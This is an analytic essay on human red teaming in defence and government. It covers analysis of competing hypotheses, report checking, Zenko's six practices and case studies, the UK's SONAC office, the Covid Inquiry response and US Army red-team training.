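Analysis of competing hypotheses is a way of choosing between explanations by looking for evidence against each one. The team lists mutually exclusive explanations as the columns of a table. The rows are the important pieces of evidence, including things that ought to be there but aren't, and any assumptions the planners have relied on. The team marks each cell with a tick if the evidence is consistent with the explanation, a cross if it is inconsistent, or "N/A". The explanation with the fewest crosses ranks first. Ticks don't count towards the ranking, because the same fact can fit several explanations.

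The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates the method with Fantasia, an imaginary country whose capital has suffered a series of car bombings. Fantasia is at war with its neighbour, Beravia. The Jugland Liberation Front is fighting for the south's independence, and the Fantasian Brotherhood, a right-wing movement in the army, wants to overthrow the government and end the war. The Ministry ranks the Front as the most likely culprit, followed by the Brotherhood and then Beravia's special forces. In the table below, the suspects and criteria are the Ministry's, but the ticks and crosses are invented to show how the counting works.

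| Criterion | Beravian special forces | Jugland Liberation Front | Fantasian Brotherhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous use of this method | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Claimed responsibility | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Consistent with stated aims | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sophisticated method | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Tolerance for civilian casualties | N/A | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reports of operators in the area | ✗ | ✓ | N/A |
| **Contradictions** | **3** | **1** | **2** |

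With these marks, the Front comes first, the Brotherhood second and Beravia third, as in the Ministry's ranking. The row on stated aims does not affect the order, because all three suspects fit it.

The Ministry also tells the team to ask what would follow if a piece of evidence were wrong. If the claim of responsibility turns out to be a forgery and the Front denies the attacks, one tick becomes a cross. The Front and the Brotherhood then tie on two crosses, with Beravia still on three. If the Front has always boasted of its bombings, the team may treat the denial as especially strong evidence against its guilt and enter a double cross, which the Ministry allows. If the double cross counts as two, the Front has three crosses and the Brotherhood becomes the chief suspect. The Ministry doesn't say how much a double cross should count, so the team has to decide before it fills in the table.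 The team should also tell the sponsor that its conclusion depends on a single disputed claim.

The table includes only hypotheses that someone has thought of. The Ministry asks for a wide range of them but has no step for checking that the list is complete. On Iraq, nobody had proposed an account close to the truth, so the technique would not have supplied the right answer.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in the method and were told to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. Nine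 of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who answered (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%.

This is partly because the trained analysts did not follow the method they had been taught. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by contradictions alone, and 19 counted evidence for as well as against. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table, whereas all 16 of the untrained analysts whose reasoning could be followed were consistent. Training did have some benefit, as 15 trained analysts checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst.

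The method also has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. In the tribe problem, the Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda 5%, and after all the evidence their probabilities were 46% and 8%. Both had risen by roughly half, so the evidence fitted the two tribes about equally well, and the Conda were more likely because they were six times as numerous. Only three of the trained analysts used the population figures, compared with 13 of the untrained.

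A defender of the technique could object that a puzzle with exact percentages is better solved with a calculator than with a table of ticks. Dhami and colleagues reply that if the method does not help with a tidy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one. But their analysts worked alone, so the experiment does not show whether the table helps a team discuss its disagreements. Earlier studies were too small to support firm conclusions. In one with 24 participants, the method reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among people with no analytic experience.

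British guidance on the method is also inconsistent. Dhami and colleagues point out that under a 2013 manual from UK Defence Intelligence, part of the same ministry, analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. These totals measure support for a hypothesis, whereas analysts following the 2021 handbook count contradictions, so two British teams could apply the technique to the same evidence and favour different hypotheses. A red team is safest using the table to find which evidence its members disagree about, and recording separately how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

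### Reporting, and checking the report

The team may report in writing, in a briefing or both. The UK Ministry of Defence expects both the sponsor and the planners to see the findings. It wants criticism to be fair, justifiable and impersonal without avoiding hard truths. Showing the planners a draft lets them correct factual mistakes, but the team should keep control of its judgements. Such mistakes matter more in a red team's report than in most documents, because they give a hostile reader an easy reason to ignore the rest.

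The Ministry's "quality of information check" is designed to catch them. The team lists every source, checks that the authors have represented it accurately, and asks whether it is credible. It then asks whether the range of sources is wide enough, whether they show signs of bias or misinformation, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and whether the authors have handled ambiguous information properly. The 2021 handbook does badly on its own test:

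| Subject | As printed | Correct | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of the retracted study linking the MMR vaccine to autism | *British Medical Journal* | *The Lancet* | None |
| Date of the attack on the World Trade Center | 9 September 2001 | 11 September 2001 | A popular book on risk |
| Time Iraq supposedly needed to deploy chemical weapons, in the British government's dossier | 40 minutes | 45 minutes | None |
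| States that attacked Israel in October 1973 | Egypt and Jordan | Egypt and Syria | None |
| Date of the "invisible gorilla" experiment on attention | 2010 | 1999 | The psychologists' book of 2010 |

Three of the five have no source, so the team would have noticed a gap at the first step. The MMR passage names the wrong journal and also misdescribes the study. The Ministry says the study compared a rise in vaccinations with a rise in autism diagnoses, but it was a report on 12 children. The Fantasia material also contains a mistake in the pessimistic forecast for the country, where a "marked increase in investment" leads to armed conflict between militias, apparently because two rows of a table were run together.

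These mistakes show that a document issued under the authority of the Chiefs of Staff can contain errors that an attentive outsider would catch in an afternoon. They don't undermine the procedures or show how the Ministry reviewed the text. They can be explained without groupthink, because people seldom look up what they are sure they remember. An assumptions review would not have helped, since a wrong date contains no signal word such as "typically". The Ministry invites comments on factual accuracy, but its GOV.UK page, last updated in October 2021, lists no later edition.

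The handbook fails more seriously at the step of checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Most of its 24 footnotes support its account of how people go wrong. None cites a test of any technique it recommends, although the Ministry calls the premortem "very effective". A red team that made such a claim about a plan should expect the planners to ask for evidence. Before it reports, a red team should have someone who did not help write the draft look up every name, date and figure in it, starting with the most familiar ones.

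## Why some red teams are heeded and others ignored

A red team can check every name and figure in its report and still change nothing, because the sponsor decides whether to act on it. Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, returns to this point throughout *Red Team*. He drew on 17 case studies and over 200 interviews with professional red teamers, according to the Council's *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015), and was one of the first civilians to attend UFMCS. The red teamers he interviewed knew the work firsthand, but they had an obvious interest in believing that their bosses should have listened to them.

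Zenko uses "red teaming" more broadly than the UK Ministry of Defence does. He includes simulations, such as the US Navy SEALs' rehearsals for the raid on Osama bin Laden, and vulnerability probes, such as when hackers showed they could steal phone data through Verizon's miniature indoor cell towers. In his third category, alternative analysis, people outside the planning group re-examine a judgement or strategy. This is closest to what the Ministry means by a red team, while a simulation often needs a red cell.

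### The six practices

The first column below lists Zenko's six best practices as worded in Fowler's *Book Review*. James King's review in *Small Wars Journal* describes what happens when the boss does not support the team, when findings are filed away, and when an organisation red teams too much. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the practices.

| Practice | What it asks for | What its absence looks like |
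|---|---|---|
| The boss must buy in | The leader backs the team and lets it criticise the leader's own policies | The team works hard to no effect, and members soften their findings |
| Outside and objective, while inside and aware | Members know the organisation without sharing its stake in the plan | The report repeats the staff's view, or misunderstands the plan |
| Fearless skeptics with finesse | Members doubt freely and can criticise people without alienating them | Members keep quiet, or planners stop listening |
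| Have a big bag of tricks | The team fits its methods to the problem | The team runs the same exercise whatever the question |
| Be willing to hear bad news and act on it | The sponsor decides what to do about each finding | The report goes into a file |
| Red team just enough, but no more | The organisation limits how often it challenges itself | Staff spend so long answering challenges that other work stops |

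Zenko does not present these as a recipe. King notes that red teamers cringe at the term "best practice" and that the chapter opens by quoting advice to run from it.

Only the sponsor can commit to red teaming, act on bad news or limit how much of it is done. Even a capable team leader can do little about these, and should find out whether the sponsor will do them before accepting the task.

### Three of Zenko's cases

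During the 1990s, a red team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) secretly tested American airport and airline security. It repeatedly exposed serious weaknesses, but the airlines and the FAA's leaders consistently ignored its findings, according to Wing Commander Mal Craghill's review in the RAF's *Air Power Review*. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time, and that managers had ordered it not to write up some results or retest the worst airports. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public.

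The case supports acting on bad news, but it doesn't show that doing so would have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. The red team had smuggled guns and bombs past the screeners. The hijackers seem to have relied on short knives, and the rules of the time did not prohibit blades under four inches. Better screening might have caught the hijackers, but banning short knives would have addressed the threat more directly. The airlines ran the checkpoints and would have paid much of the cost of improving them, so the FAA's leaders may have understood the warning and decided not to impose the expense.

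Millennium Challenge 2002 was a wargame and live exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, a red cell. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated the ships and later told Van Riper to put his air defences where the other side could destroy them. He gave up command in protest. The final report by Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, conceded that the controllers had constrained the opposing force so much that the outcome was scripted.

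Refloating the fleet was defensible, because thousands of troops had assembled for three weeks of training and stopping after the first battle would have wasted most of that time. Presenting the later American victory as a test of the new concepts is much harder to defend. The controllers could have recorded the first result, restarted the game and reported both outcomes. The case supports the fifth practice. It also supports the first, since the command wanted an opponent but did not want it to act freely.

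The book's main example of successful red teaming is the 2011 review of the intelligence on bin Laden's suspected compound in Pakistan. Craghill writes that the Obama administration used three separate red teams to check whether bin Laden was there. In journalists' later accounts, the leader of the CIA team put the probability at 95%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, at 60%, and the most sceptical reviewers at 40% or lower. Morell told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid.

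The reviews showed the president how far informed people disagreed about much the same evidence, which a single agreed figure would have hidden. They did not settle the question or stop the operation. Michael Leiter, who directed the National Counterterrorism Center, had pressed for the last review partly so that no later inquiry could find that the government had failed to red team the intelligence. That motive could easily have produced a token exercise, but Leiter's analysts had full access and reported before the decision. Their work supports the practice of being outside and objective while inside and aware.

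The simulations had a more visible effect. Craghill says they helped the planners identify problems such as the loss of a helicopter and prepare a response, and a helicopter did crash during the raid. Estimating the chance that bin Laden was at home would not have prepared the planners for a crash, so this part of the case supports using a range of red-teaming methods.

### What the cases can prove

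Zenko mostly chose cases whose outcomes he already knew. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide to the book lists the FAA and Millennium Challenge among the failures to use red teams properly, and the bin Laden raid among the successes. If bin Laden had not been in the compound, the book might have presented the analyst who gave a 40% chance that he was there as someone who was right but ignored, although the quality of the analysis would have been the same.

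Suppose that 100 red teams each warn that a plan will fail, every sponsor ignores the warning, and ten plans fail. An author who starts from the failures will find ten ignored warnings, all correct, and miss the 90 false alarms. The sponsors may also have had good reason to ignore the warnings. If heeding a warning costs £1 million and always prevents the failure, a sponsor who knows that one warning in ten is right should heed it only when failure would cost more than £10 million. By that test the FAA should have acted even on a doubtful warning, because an attack on an airliner would cost far more than better screening. This argument depends on the size of the possible loss and doesn't require red teams to be usually right.

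"The boss must buy in" merely describes success if the only evidence of buy-in is that the boss acted on the report. A boss may also act because the findings are convenient, as with the "hatchet jobs" that the UK Ministry of Defence warns about. King says Zenko tells the story of General Stanley McChrystal's bad experience with a red team in Afghanistan as a warning about commanders who don't buy in, without suggesting that McChrystal should have turned its assessment into policy. That distinction is fair, because a boss can heed a red team by considering its argument and rejecting it for a good reason.

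Six months after *Red Team* came out, Zenko reported in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that leaders praise dissent in the abstract but seldom cultivate it, because they believe they already know what is going on or that somebody will warn them in time. He added that employees who cannot criticise small things will not suddenly speak up about big ones. An outsider can therefore observe how leaders treat minor criticism before there is any red team. A commander who punishes a captain for questioning the date of a meeting is unlikely to welcome a report questioning the campaign.

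Zenko also found that leaders are more willing to have others examine their operations than their ideas, and more willing to study a competitor than themselves. In military commands, he wrote, many analysts think like the enemy, but at most a handful challenge the assumptions of the command's own plan. That would explain why sponsors accept a red cell more easily than a red team. The FAA case fits less well, since the team tested checkpoints rather than ideas, but Zenko says his findings apply mainly to alternative analysis.

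Zenko's evidence is informal and comes from interviews, talks, and conversations with junior staff who approached him after the talks to describe their problems. When he followed up, none could report any red teaming in their organisations, but people content with their bosses would have had less reason to approach him. The six practices are best treated as sensible questions to ask about a red team, since nobody has measured how much difference each one makes.

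### The Ministry of Defence's challenge office

In 2021, the year its handbook moved away from formal red teams, the UK Ministry of Defence created a standing office to run them. The Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC) compares Britain's long-term strengths with those of its rivals and tests the department's thinking. *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State's Office* called it the department's "main bulwark of critical thinking". SONAC advised the Defence Secretary directly, so it had the most senior sponsor available.

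By November 2023 the office had about 25 staff and had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, including some rapid ones on Ukraine, according to the Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). It also let people across defence submit papers challenging current policy. The number of exercises does not measure how many decisions changed as a result.

The public statements of its first director, the historian Rob Johnson, are hard to interpret. In October 2022 he told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that the government's main defence and security review was sound and its policies had broadly proved correct (*Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022). After stepping down in 2024 he told the *Financial Times*, in the words of a headline from Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, that the military was unprepared for "conflict of any scale". In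 May 2025 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the defence budget was £10 billion to £16 billion short and that five combat brigades were far too few.

Serving officials are expected to defend government policy in public, so a reviewer can't judge a challenge office by what its director says while in post. Johnson may have been much blunter in private. He told the Commons committee that colleagues would call him "a fierce critical friend".

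One MP asked Johnson whether the Defence Secretary had simply not been listening. He replied that it was "not for want of trying", and attributed much of the difficulty to negotiations between defence secretaries, the Treasury and the prime minister's office. On this account, the boss may have bought in but lacked the money to act. Lester (2026), in *Give Process a Chance*, similarly calls SONAC "a useful attempt" that could not fix the department's deeper weaknesses, and says that the government of the time was too weak politically to bring about wider change. Zenko's first practice should therefore also require that the boss control whatever is needed to act on the findings.

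In a smaller example Johnson gave the committee, the Ministry ran a wargame of an armed attack on Britain. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's response to emergencies, was unenthusiastic because it considered the subject its own responsibility, but its officials promised a plan by November 2024. Johnson later noticed a web page of emergency advice for the public, and pointed out that people would probably lose electricity first and be unable to read it.

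The office survived a change of government. In July 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard said in a written answer to Parliament, *Ministry of Defence: Public Appointments* (2025), that there were no plans to abolish it and that it had about 30 staff. Malcolm Chalmers, a defence scholar, became Head of Review and Challenge and would set its tasks, while a civil servant at deputy director level ran it day to day. Chalmers can challenge the Defence Board, the department's senior decision-making body, so the office has good access. But his duties also include advising on strategy, working closely with the staff who write it, and helping with strategic communications, and he would be badly placed to challenge a strategy he had helped to write and present.

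An office that depends on one politician must also win new support when that politician leaves. Ben Wallace set up SONAC, Grant Shapps inherited it, and John Healey created Chalmers's post. Healey resigned in June 2026 in a dispute over defence funding, as RUSI's *John Healey resigns as defence secretary over MoD funding row* (2026) records.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendation

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended in 2024 that all four UK governments use red teams from outside government and the Civil Service to challenge their preparations for national emergencies.

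In its January 2025 response, the UK Government agreed that red teams were effective but mostly offered internal ones. It cited SONAC's network of red teamers across departments, the Cabinet Office's own exercises, and training that had reached over 680 civil servants in six months. It did, however, promise eight standing groups of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, to review risk assessments. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described ministers as non-committal about external red teams. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response accepted the principle of scrutiny from outside the Civil Service.

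The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (July 2025) planned a red teaming pilot for autumn 2025, leading to a broader capability in autumn 2026, run by the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office and the departments responsible for each risk could then call on it "on a case by case basis", which leaves the choice largely to the people whose plans need testing. The American intelligence agencies had the same freedom over Iraq and did not use their red teams.

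The government responded more strongly to a different recommendation, for an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparedness. It declined to create the body but accepted that it needed outside scrutiny to reduce the risk of groupthink. It planned expert panels, each with a chair from outside government, to review the major national risks in turn from April 2026 by reading the plans and interviewing officials. It also promised to publish the panels' conclusions and what it had done in response, except where secrecy prevented it. The Cabinet Office doesn't call these panels red teams, but they come closer to what the Inquiry wanted from red teams than the red-teaming capability does. The panels don't depend on departments asking for them, and readers can compare their published advice with the government's response.

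### Red teaming in the US Army after UFMCS

The US Army, by contrast, stopped funding UFMCS in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities, according to Oren (2026) in *Maximize Your Returns*. His source, a *Forbes* article from October 2020, could only have reported a plan, but Oren describes the school's teaching in the past tense and asks the Army to "reestablish" a formal school. General Schoomaker supported UFMCS when it opened, and the school apparently did not survive the loss of that kind of support.

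Lex Oren Jr., a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, argues that the Army needs trained red teamers in divisions, brigades and battalions, not only on the staffs of the most senior commanders. In September 2024 he found 235 positions coded for qualified red teamers across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve, roughly one for every 4,000 soldiers. The Army's planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times. Oren wants the Army to restore the training and add the qualification to existing posts, which he says would require few new ones.

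These figures show that red teaming is rare in the Army, but not that the Army's plans are worse as a result. Oren supports that claim mainly with historical examples. A retired general told him that expert red-team analysis had helped the 7th Infantry Division in the 1989 invasion of Panama. The United States had overwhelming military superiority there, and one participant's recollection cannot show what red teaming contributed. Oren also says that red teams could have prevented the Army from misjudging what would bring victory in Iraq, but he does not compare units that used red teams with units that did not.

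Oren's proposal is also hard to reconcile with the practice of red teaming just enough. He wants red teamers involved in every stage of planning and concedes that their methods may slow it down. A division with weeks to prepare probably has time for this, but a battalion of about 600 people with a few hours to write an order may not. The UK Ministry of Defence's quick techniques look better suited to the battalion. Red teamers who join in every stage would also give up much of their independence.

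### Signs that a sponsor heeds a red team

An outsider may not be allowed to read a red team's report, but can often ask for dates, responsibilities and outcomes without seeing secret material. These are good signs:

- The team reported while the planners could still change the plan.
- Someone other than the planning group can call in the team.
- The sponsor can name something that changed, or give a specific reason for rejecting the main finding.
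- A named person must act on each accepted finding by a set date, and the team goes back to check.
- If the controllers of a simulation restarted it or changed its rules, the report includes the first result.
- At least one finding was unwelcome to the sponsor, and its author did not suffer for it.
- The organisation keeps a record of decisions that changed, and not just of exercises held.
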